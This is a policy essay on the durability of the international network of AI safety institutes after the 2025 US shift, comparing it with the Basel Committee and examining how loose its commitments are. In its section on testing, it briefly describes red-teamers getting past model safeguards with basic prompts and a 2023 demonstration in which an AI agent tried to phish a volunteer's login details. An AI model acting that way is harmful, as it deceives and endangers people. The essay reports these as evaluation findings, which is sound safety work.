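# Durability of the international network of AI safety institutes after the 2025 US policy shift

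## The network of AI safety institutes and the Basel Committee in outline

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ("the Network") is a group of ten government bodies that test advanced AI models and compare their methods and findings. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, and the United States was its first chair. Since December 2025, the Network's official name has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

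The Network has no treaty behind it, only its members' statement that they would cooperate. Within seven months of that statement, a new US administration had given the American institute a different job. The Basel Committee is a natural comparison because bank supervisors have used it to cooperate without a treaty since the 1970s. It writes banking standards that no country is legally required to adopt, and it has outlasted many governments. However, bank supervisors have domestic powers that most AI safety institutes lack.

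### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. Some countries use other names: France had an AI Evaluation Center, and Singapore gave the work to its Digital Trust Centre. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical government bodies that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers.

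Most of the work is testing, known in the field as evaluation. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes how Britain's institute does it. In the least demanding method, staff write questions on a dangerous subject, put them to a model and mark the answers. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of the models tested rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Such scores are limited evidence, since knowing the textbook is far from being able to make a pathogen, but testers can use them to decide what to examine more closely.

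Testers can then use slower methods. In red-teaming, experts spend time trying to get past a model's safeguards. In an early project with the company Faculty AI, users got past them immediately with basic prompts. An uplift study measures how much further a would-be attacker gets with the model than with existing tools such as web search. For AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with little supervision, testers set a task and watch how far the agent gets. In a 2023 demonstration, an agent tried to steal a student volunteer's login details. It researched the student well and drafted a convincing email, then got stuck setting up an account to send it from. Testers still use this method, although models have improved greatly since then.

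With one exception, the Network's members are not regulators. If an institute finds that a new model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon, its staff can warn the company, brief ministers and publish some of what they found, but they cannot stop the release or fine anyone. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the British science and technology department (DSIT) when it set up its institute, says that the institute "is not a regulator", would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model and would not certify any system as safe. The exception is the European Union's AI Office, which tests models much as an institute does and also regulates the whole AI market in the EU.

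An institute without legal powers mostly tests what companies let it test, and Thurnherr (2025) pointed out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that companies may withhold information from it. The British and American institutes had an advantage because the companies building the most advanced models were in their jurisdictions. Araujo and colleagues suspected that being part of government also helped, since a company that refuses to cooperate risks stricter rules later. If they are right, an institute's access depends partly on whether the current government looks willing to make such rules.

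### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain moved first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to work on the most advanced models. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute that month and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Japan followed in February 2024. The EU launched its AI Office early that year, and by the autumn Singapore, Canada and France had similar bodies, some of which had little to show publicly yet.

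The institutes were small. Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's funding at around £100 million until 2030, with dozens of researchers, and the American institute's at $10 million for 2024/2025, with around a dozen staff. By the autumn of 2024, when Araujo and colleagues were writing, only the British institute had published significant work on testing particular models. The Japanese institute planned to do no research and development itself and to draw on what other countries' institutes produced, which made an international network close to a necessity for it.

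The idea of a network became official at the second summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. The statement lists steps that they "may" take, such as sharing information about models and building tests together, and declares a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". It sets no date or budget and does not name the partners. In its press release that day, the UK government described the agreement in much firmer terms, as having committed nations to work together to launch a network.

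The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The ten founding members were the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia.

The network's membership differs slightly from the group in Seoul. Germany and Italy backed the Seoul statement but took no seats of their own, although both belong to the EU, which has one. Kenya joined the network without having been party to the statement. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" and named research, testing, guidance and inclusion as its first areas of work.

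Donald Trump had won the US presidential election two weeks before the meeting, so the American hosts knew they would be out of office in January. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told the meeting that "advancing as quickly as possible, just because we can" without thinking about the consequences would not be smart, TIME reported.

The Network had very little of its own when it started, judging by a fact sheet from NIST, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch...* (2024). The US institute took the chair, and members still had to discuss the details of governance and structure and how often they would meet. The fact sheet does not mention a secretariat, staff or an operating budget.

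The more than $11 million linked to the network was for research on synthetic content (images, sound and text made by AI) and never passed through a common fund. The US aid agency USAID set aside $3.8 million for work in its partner countries, including research on synthetic content. Australia and Korea backed research through their own national bodies, and the Knight Foundation, a US philanthropy, put in $3 million. The total comes to about $11 million if only one year of the Australian and Korean pledges is counted.

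Before the meeting, the members had done one piece of shared work, a joint testing exercise, in which several institutes test the same model with shared methods and compare results. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led it. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its command of several languages. They found that small differences in method can change the result, so an institute that wants to rely on another's results has to know how the other got them. The Network had no staff of its own, so it depended on its members to organise this kind of work.

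### The change in Washington

Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. On 3 June his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the new centre would continue to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In 2026 the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, as Terrill reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026), and NIST now calls the body the Center for Advancing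 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

It has been the American member of the Network under all three names, and is called "the US centre" here. The United States had chaired the Network. Britain took over that work as coordinator when the Network was renamed in December 2025, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

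### The Basel Committee

At the end of 1974, after the West German bank Herstatt had failed that year amid serious trouble in the currency and banking markets, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich economies, set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Banks had spread across borders, and one early aim was to make sure that no foreign branch escaped supervision. *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the committee, dates its first meeting to February 1975 and reports three or four meetings a year since. The committee has grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or bank supervisors. Its *Organisation and governance* page lists four from the United States: the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It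 also still lists Russia's central bank, though that bank's access to meetings is suspended. Senior officials attend the meetings, typically heads of supervision or deputy governors, and a permanent secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel supports them between meetings.

The Committee's best-known products are capital standards. A bank's capital is, roughly, the owners' own money in the business, which takes the first losses when loans go bad. A capital standard sets how much capital a bank must have for the risks it runs. In 1988 the Committee set the minimum at 8% of risk-weighted assets, which members were to put in place by the end of 1992. Risk-weighting means that safer assets count for less, so a bank with $100 million of loans needs $8 million of capital if the loans count in full and $4 million if they count at half. Banks would often rather hold less capital,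 so a country with lax rules can give its own banks an edge. Removing that edge was one reason for a common minimum, though the minimum was not legally binding. The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that the Committee's decisions, which members make by consensus, "do not have legal force" and that it relies on members' commitments instead.

Basel standards are what lawyers call soft law, meaning written international standards that states agree to follow without being legally bound to. A state that ignores one lets down the other members but does not break international law, as it would by breaching a treaty. The standards can still become binding within a country. Committee members undertake to write them into their own rules by an agreed date, and once they have done so, banks there must comply or face action from their supervisor. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision*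 (2021) explains that the Committee has no enforcement power, so it encourages members to use whatever authority they have at home. The 1988 standard eventually took effect in virtually every country with internationally active banks, including many that were not on the Committee.

The Network's agreements are softer than the Basel Committee's. Its members wrote what they "plan" and "intend" to do but set no deadlines, and most of the institutes have no rulebook to which they could add an agreed method. If a member loses interest, there may be no domestic law to keep that method in use.

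Officials in both groups also answer to governments that can lose elections, though a change of government need not end a country's participation. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government backed the Seoul statement in May 2024 and lost office in July, and its Labour successor still took Britain into the Network. But Labour may have wanted the same thing as the Conservatives, in which case the other members did not need to hold Britain to its commitment. The American case is a harder test of whether ties between officials can preserve a promise after the government that made it is replaced, because the new administration openly wanted something else.

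## What members promised, and what it means to anchor a promise

In San Francisco, members issued a mission statement and a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI. Some members and a few private funders also pledged specific amounts of money. But the two statements are worded so loosely that the United States, or any other member, could stop most of the work in them without clearly breaking its word.

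### The wording of the two statements

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes never uses the word "commit". In it, members "aim", "intend", "plan" and "hope", often only "as appropriate". The network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) does use the word, but it commits "the Network" and no member in particular. The EU's AI Office coordinated that statement with Britain, according to the European Commission.

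| Document | Undertaking | Wording | Could an outsider tell if a member broke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Build a common technical understanding of risks and remedies | "aim to facilitate" | No |
| Mission statement | Encourage a general approach to AI safety worldwide | "intend to encourage" | No |
| Mission statement | Put joint effort into research, testing, guidance and inclusion | "intend to prioritize", "in line with our mandates" | No, because each government sets its own institute's mandate |
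| Mission statement | Advance research on risks and capabilities | "plan" | Only if a member published nothing at all |
| Mission statement | Share the most relevant research results | "plan", "as appropriate" | No, because outsiders cannot see what a member keeps back |
| Mission statement | Develop common best practices for testing | "plan to work towards" | Outsiders could see that none had appeared, but not who was at fault |
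| Mission statement | Run joint tests and share results of domestic ones | "may include", "as appropriate" | Outsiders could notice a lack of joint tests, but this would break nothing |
| Mission statement | Find shared ways to interpret tests | "plan to facilitate", "where appropriate" | No |
| Mission statement | Share information and tools with other countries, to build up their capacity | "plan to actively engage", "where appropriate", "hope" | Only if a member did nothing at all |
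| Mission statement | Collaborate broadly with partners | "are dedicated to" | No |
| Joint statement | Establish a shared scientific basis for risk assessment | "is committed to" | Outsiders could see whether one appeared, but no single member promised it |
| Joint statement | Carry out joint risk assessments and research | "may involve" | Outsiders could notice their absence, but this would break nothing |
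| Joint statement | Make risk assessments actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible | "should" | In part, by checking a published assessment against the list |

The last row is the most concrete. According to the joint statement, institutes should assess risks at regular intervals, including before a model's release where appropriate, and should document their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. A reader could check a published assessment against these recommendations. However, the same document lets members "retain flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt any risk assessments", so an institute that ignored the recommendations could say it was using that flexibility.

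The phrase "in line with our mandates" matters most for the American case. A mandate is the purpose a government gives a body, and the government can change it without asking anyone abroad. Washington changed the US centre's mandate in June 2025. From then on, the centre could follow its new instructions and still keep the promise it had made in San Francisco.

Nobody had the job of checking whether members kept their promises, either. Dai compared how treaty regimes gather information on compliance and found that they vary greatly. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, an international organisation carries out routine and special inspections. The Network's two founding documents provide for no inspections or progress reports, so outsiders have only what each institute decides to publish.

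A promise can be easy to check without being legally binding. A week after the launch, the head of Korea's institute, Kim Myung-joo, talked to reporters about its plans. Korea had promised to sign memorandums of understanding with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The founding documents contain no promise as easy to check as whether those memorandums were signed.

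### What became of the money

NIST listed six pledges at the launch. Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, and counting all four years raises the total pledged from about $11 million to about $16.7 million.

The American pledge probably fared worst. The aid agency USAID was to provide $3.8 million in the fiscal year ending in September 2025. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83% of the agency's programmes. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* reported that the cuts affected USAID's work on helping other countries develop AI. The government also took back money it had already promised. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that USAID's new obligations to Afghanistan for the year were negative for that reason. It is unclear whether USAID spent any of the $3.8 million. This is weak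 evidence about the Network, though, because an administration closing an entire aid agency is unlikely to have given much thought to one small AI pledge.

Korea's pledge looks safer. Kim told the same reporters that Korea had already allocated a budget for the following year to deal with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Deepfake detection was still one of the institute's key projects in October 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon Visits AI Safety Research Institute*. Kim also said that month that the institute would have much more money in 2026 (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). None of this accounts for the $1.8 million a year specifically, but it suggests that Korea wanted to do this research anyway. The same may be true of Australia. NIST wrote that Australia's national science agency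 "is investing" about $1.42 million a year, which suggests the programme was already running.

The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropies had set up, promised $1 million. In late 2024 it asked for proposals on synthetic content and several other subjects. The Meridian Institute, which managed the fund, then announced its own closure, and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over the fund. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in all, and no project title mentions synthetic content. The announcement came in December 2025, according to the forum's page on the fund. The fund may still have kept its promise, because the pledge was for work on "safeguards" against risks from what models produce, and several of the 11 projects could count as that. It is also unclear what happened to the other $3.25 million,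 which the Knight Foundation and the Omidyar Network promised.

All this money was meant to support a shared research agenda on synthetic content, where the American change of course is easier to see. In October 2024 the US centre was urging public and private funders to back such research, which it called a priority in the US AI Safety Institute's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content*. Australia and Canada led the work on the agenda and published it in July 2025. Nine members supported the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025). The United States was the only member that did not, even though support required little. Supporters would use the agenda as a reference when planning their work, and it was "not binding on Network members".

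### What anchoring means

Peers anchor a member's promise when the member keeps it but would have dropped it without them. Nobody can directly observe what the member would have done without its peers. At best, the record shows whether the member kept its promise, and members often keep promises for reasons unrelated to their peers.

Domestic law can be one of those reasons. The EU's AI Office is a regulator with legal duties, so it would keep examining AI models even if every other member left the Network. Bank supervisors are in a similar position once they have written a Basel standard into their own rules. Their peers may have had a lot of influence on the rule's adoption, but it then binds the banks whatever the peers do, and a government that no longer wants it has to repeal it.

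A member may also keep a promise because it already wanted to do what it promised. Korea seems to have funded deepfake research because it was worried about deepfakes. The Trump administration wanted the US centre to keep testing models for cyber and biological dangers, so the other members can't take credit if it does.

Finally, some promises are too vague to break. A member that "plans" to share results "as appropriate" keeps its word even if it shares nothing. Counting such promises as kept would make almost any international group look successful.

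A thought experiment separates these cases from anchoring. Suppose two institutes run identical testing programmes. Each tests whether every major new model can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, uses methods the Network has agreed on, and sends its results to the other members. Then the other members disappear. A year later, institute A is still testing because its minister wants to know what the models can do. Institute B has stopped. Its finance ministry had long wanted to cut the programme, and its director had always prevented this by saying that foreign partners expected the results. The other members were anchoring B's programme but not A's, though nobody could have known this from the two institutes' reports beforehand.

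A list of meetings and completed tests can't show whether the Network anchors its members' promises. Better evidence comes when a member's own reasons for keeping a promise disappear, for example because a new government has different priorities. If the member still keeps it, and no domestic law requires it to, peer pressure is a plausible explanation. Officials might also leave traces of that pressure, such as a budget request that mentions partners' expectations, or a programme that restarts after other members complain.

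The definition has some awkward cases. B might have stopped because its partners used to write the test questions and it couldn't write its own. That counts as anchoring, although the partners were helping B rather than pressing it. Years of meetings might have convinced A's minister that testing was worthwhile. The other members' influence would then outlast them, and the thought experiment would miss it. Peers can also have the opposite effect, because an institute may leave work undone when it knows others are doing it. Japan's institute planned from the start to rely on other countries' research, so it might have to start doing its own if the other members vanished.

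### Easy promises and hard ones

Scholars have long argued about why states keep their agreements, mostly with treaties in mind. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assumed that states generally tend to do what they have agreed to do. They thought nobody could prove this, because there is no sensible way to count acts of compliance. Iraq, for example, had invaded Iran and Kuwait but had respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how many acts of compliance that should count as.

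Chayes and Chayes had reasons for finding the assumption plausible. States choose which treaties to join and negotiate the terms to suit themselves. Officials are short of time, so once a rule exists they tend to follow it instead of reassessing each time whether it is worthwhile, and anyone who wants to break it openly has to win over their colleagues. Chayes and Chayes also argued that states often fall short without having decided to cheat. The terms may be unclear, the state may lack the means to carry them out, or social and economic conditions may have changed in ways it can't control. On this view, punishment does little good, and it is better to settle disputes about what the terms mean, give technical and financial help, and make it easy to see what each state is doing.

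Chayes and Chayes knew that members can keep an agreement without solving the problem it addresses. Members of the whaling convention fully complied with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that a good record may show only that states make easy promises. They imagined a school board member who favours cutting music budgets. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She hears very few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

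Comparing agreements fairly requires knowing how hard they are to keep. Downs and colleagues called this the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a promise has no depth, peers have nothing to anchor, because the member would have done the same anyway.

They used a model of tariffs to show why depth matters. Without a deal, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut them, but either could do better for a while by cheating, and as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. Each country is deterred from cheating by the threat that the other will put its own tariffs back up for some time. The deal holds if a cheat would lose at least as much from this punishment as it gained. In the model, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5% cut in tariffs,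 but even a threat to end cooperation forever can't protect a cut of more than about 37%, because countries care less about losses further in the future. At the model's 5% interest rate, an endless punishment weighs only 19 times as much as losing the benefits of the deal for one period.

Downs and colleagues objected to treating the good record of shallow agreements as evidence that deep ones would also last without enforcement. They saw nothing wrong with shallow agreements themselves.

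The Network's mission statement is very shallow by this measure. Britain was already testing models and describing its methods in public, and the first joint test came before the launch. Even if members continue this kind of work for years, that will be weak evidence that they can hold one another to anything difficult. But a shallow agreement can be a way to begin. Chayes and Chayes noted that some treaties are umbrella agreements, which build consensus before more specific rules follow, and the Network's members described their four areas of work as "a first step".

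Some of the promises may also need little enforcement. The tariff model applies when a state gains by cheating while others keep their word. Agreeing on how to test an AI model is more like agreeing on which side of the road to drive on, since an institute gains little by using a different method from everyone else. Sharing results is closer to the tariff case, because a member could read what the others send and withhold its own.

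Chayes and Chayes's explanation for broken promises fits the smaller institutes well. Korea's institute opened a week after the launch with eight staff on loan from a research institute and a plan to reach about 30, while Britain's had about 130. If Korea had contributed little in its first year, a shortage of people would have been a more likely reason than bad faith, and help from a larger institute would have done more good than a complaint. Their argument about official habit is harder to apply because it depends on there being a rule to follow, and an official whose minister wants to stop sharing results can find little support in the words "as appropriate".

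It doesn't explain the American case well either. The administration changed course in 2025 by choice, not because the terms were unclear or because it lacked the means to carry them out. The change also made the American promise deeper, though its wording stayed the same. In November 2024 the US centre was promising things it wanted to do. For an administration suspicious of what governments had done in the name of AI safety, keeping the same promises would have been a concession. Anchoring would have been useful at that point, but the other members had very little in the text to appeal to.

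### What institutes could share, and why they might hold it back

Sharing information is the part of the mission statement that could have required members to give something up. Thurnherr wrote that members had "committed to share" research findings and test results as appropriate, which is firmer than the word they adopted, "plan". Thurnherr then asked what Britain and the United States would gain or lose by sharing.

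Cooperation offered real benefits. If institutes agreed on how to test models, AI companies would face fewer conflicting demands from different countries and have less reason to move to wherever standards were weakest. Other institutes could build on British and American work instead of repeating it. Openness might also reassure countries that would suffer from an AI disaster but have no access to the companies that might cause one.

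However, a company might stop cooperating with an institute that passed the company's secrets to other governments. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. Testers often have to coax a model into helping with an attack to find out whether it can, and a leaked method would show other people how to do the same. Leaked results could also point a rival towards research it hadn't thought promising.

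Thurnherr therefore proposed asking whether each kind of information is commercially sensitive and whether leaking it could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. By default, institutes could share information such as standards for testing and managing risk, software for running tests, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute. They would decide case by case about unfinished research, forecasts, detailed testing methods, and test results for models already on the market. They would normally keep some things from the Network, such as access to unreleased models, results from testing them, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, and the companies' trade secrets. They might still share some of these privately with a trusted ally.

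Institutes also have reasons to hold back that are unrelated to secrecy. Preparing information for others takes staff time. If every institute uses the same methods, they may all miss the same danger, and a strategy is harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it.

The things institutes can share most easily also require the least from them. Britain had already released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and didn't need a Network to do it. Test results on an unreleased model would be worth much more to the other members, because their governments could prepare before the model came out, but Thurnherr proposes that Britain and the United States keep those results to themselves by default. Members did not promise to share such results, which would have been a deep promise.

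A promise to share inside information would also have been hard to enforce. In the tariff model, a country keeps a promise because its partner can take away something the country values. Most of the Network's members had much less inside information than Britain and the United States, so if either had stopped sharing, the others could not have hurt it much by stopping too.

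## What the United States supplied as leading member, and what changed

The Network needed members to chair it, call and host its meetings, and provide some money and technical staff. It also needed access to the companies that build the most advanced models, which depends largely on which country has jurisdiction over them. In November 2024 the United States was ahead of the other members on some of these needs and well behind Britain on others.

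### What the United States brought to the launch

The United States hosted the first meeting and took the chair. The network had no secretariat, so the chair presumably did much of the routine work, such as setting agendas and getting members to agree on texts.

The American financial contribution was less impressive. The USAID pledge was the largest by any government for a single year, but Korea pledged almost twice as much over four years, and neither sum was for running the Network. American experts helped lead the first joint test, but the US institute had about a tenth of the British institute's staff and could not supply most of the Network's expertise.

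No other member could match the United States' access to frontier AI models, because most of the companies developing them are American. Under Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the US institute, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). It is much less clear that the other members benefited. The first joint test used a Meta model that anyone could already download, and the United States had not promised to share results from tests of unreleased models.

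The United States was the leading member mainly because it ran the meetings and was home to the main AI companies. Britain was a strong second, so the Network depended less on Washington than its launch in San Francisco might suggest.

### From safety to "dominance" in 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of federal AI law. The Commerce Department had announced the US institute within days of Biden's order, largely to carry out work the order required. The revocation did not close the institute, but it removed much of its purpose.

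Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025). The order made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so. The advisers also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. The order doesn't mention the Network, but the review covered all "actions" taken under Biden's order, so the institute's international commitments were probably as open to revision as its domestic work. For the next few months, the US government chaired the Network without having decided what it wanted from AI testing.

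Vice-President Vance gave the first public indication of the change on 11 February 2025 at the Paris AI summit, which followed those at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He also said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and gave the EU's rules on online content and data protection as examples.

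But Vance also told the audience that "America wants to partner with all of you", and asked for international regulatory regimes that would help AI develop instead of strangling it. Most of the Network's institutes had no regulatory power, so nothing in the speech ruled out working with them.

The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable. Sixty countries signed, including China, France and India, but Britain also refused. A British spokesperson told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington's lead.

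There are reasons to doubt this denial. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what the government disagreed with in the declaration. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. But Britain complained that the declaration said too little about security, which was not Vance's complaint. The Law Gazette noted that the Americans gave no reasons for refusing and that the two countries' reasons were apparently opposite. Britain may have cared about Washington's reaction without sharing its views.

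The Paris declaration was also separate from the Network's statements and covered many subjects that the institutes don't work on, so the American refusal to sign it is weak evidence about the Network. The instructions the Commerce Department gave its own institute in June are much better evidence.

Those instructions came with the institute's first change of name. FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, wrote that the body's primary role looked "more or less the same". This was fair for domestic work, since the centre would still test companies' models under voluntary agreements. But the U.S. Department of Commerce put much more emphasis on foreign rivals. It told the centre to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and check them for backdoors, which are hidden ways for outsiders to gain access or control.

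The centre's international tasks were to resist foreign regulation and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The second task could still be a good reason to attend the Network's meetings, because a government that wants American methods to prevail would want a say if ten institutes were going to agree on how to test AI agents. But the tasks did not include helping other countries build up their institutes or sharing research with them, which members had said in San Francisco they planned to do.

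In July the administration published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), under which the United States would export its "full AI technology stack", from chips and models to applications and standards, to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". The plan accused international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and of letting Chinese companies influence standards for surveillance. It named the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 among the bodies that had proposed frameworks for AI. American diplomats were to argue in such bodies for approaches that favoured innovation and countered authoritarian influence.

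The plan has the US centre lead the government's tests of advanced models for national security risks, and it tells agencies to prioritise recruiting top AI researchers. It lists AI companies, research institutions and other American agencies as the centre's partners in this work, but no foreign institutes, and its chapter on diplomacy doesn't name the Network.

Under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, allies were mostly expected to buy American technology and copy American export controls. If they sold adversaries what American companies could not, the United States might use tariffs or extend its own controls to foreign-made products. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) pointed to a weakness in this approach. Countries that worry about depending on the United States can use Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which anyone can download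 and run.

### A harder line and a weaker centre in 2026

The American position sounded harsher at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Vance had asked for a better kind of international regime a year earlier, but Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, seemed to have little use for any. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the delegates (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He said that AI governance "must be local" and warned countries against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that made them give up their self-determination.

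Yet the United States signed the summit's declaration, along with 91 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) noted that the declaration referred to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and took the signature as a sign that Washington might accept such cooperation. This seems right, though signing committed Washington to very little. Kratsios had objected to "bureaucracies and centralized control", but the Network has no staff, budget or powers of its own, so the administration could remain in it without contradicting anything he had said.

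Washington became more interested in testing during 2026 because new models proved alarmingly good at finding security flaws. On 2 June Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that he had cancelled the release of another version more than a week earlier, and that the signed order is narrower and doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that by August officials had finished a voluntary scheme for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks.

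Congress might have made the US centre more durable. The House Science Committee (2026) had a bill before it in June that would require the Commerce Department to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. An administration can rename or redirect a body it created, as this one had already done, but it would have more trouble changing one that Congress had established with tasks set by statute.

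The centre got another new name after the government switched to the term "super intelligence" in September. Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that six AI developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House and that the government might let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. If it does, American companies could write some of the standards that the Network's members had hoped to develop together.

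By then the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems. In August, members of Congress started asking why. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November also reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Two anonymous former officials were the source for this, so it is less certain than the halt in publication, which anyone can check. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions. Some critics worried that the White House might alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

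The American centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. Its predecessor, the American institute, had the same budget in 2024/2025, but Washington has since given the centre more to do. The centre has had no permanent director since Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after about three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

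The halt in publication is probably the most serious of these changes for the other members. The joint statement of November 2024 recommended assessments that others could repeat, and institutes can't repeat an evaluation they haven't seen. The centre may still send results privately to some foreign institutes, but only those institutes would benefit, and outsiders can't tell whether this is happening.

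### The ties Washington kept

While the administration was losing interest in the Network's original purpose, it signed technology agreements with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea that October. These cover much more than AI, including quantum computing and nuclear or space technology, but each provides for the US centre to work with the partner's AI institute on measuring what advanced models can do and on developing standards for them.

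That is close to the Network's purpose. The United States evidently still saw value in working with foreign institutes, but it preferred to work with one country at a time, as part of a package in which it could bargain over other things. This left the partner exposed to disputes that had nothing to do with AI safety. In December 2025 British and American newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the British agreement because of disputes over trade. It is unclear whether the suspension interrupted any work between the two institutes, but a disagreement about food standards or digital taxes would have been much less likely to delay a joint test run by ten countries.

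Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a group of countries working to secure the supply of what AI depends on, such as minerals, chips and energy. Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration, and all five belong to the Network. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that the United States announced an expansion in June 2026. The group is meant to ensure that friendly countries can build and run AI models without relying on China, and it has little to do with testing those models for danger.

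In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain, endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, an initiative that Kratsios led. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists three subjects for the initiative, none of them the risks of advanced AI: reforming scientific institutions, using AI in research and training young scientists.

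All this fits the White House's view of how a country comes to set standards. Its web page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* states, "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards", where "SI" stands for super intelligence. If most countries run American models on American chips, they will tend to adopt American ways of testing and securing them too, and meetings of experts will matter less. A government that believes this will put more effort into an export programme than into the Network.

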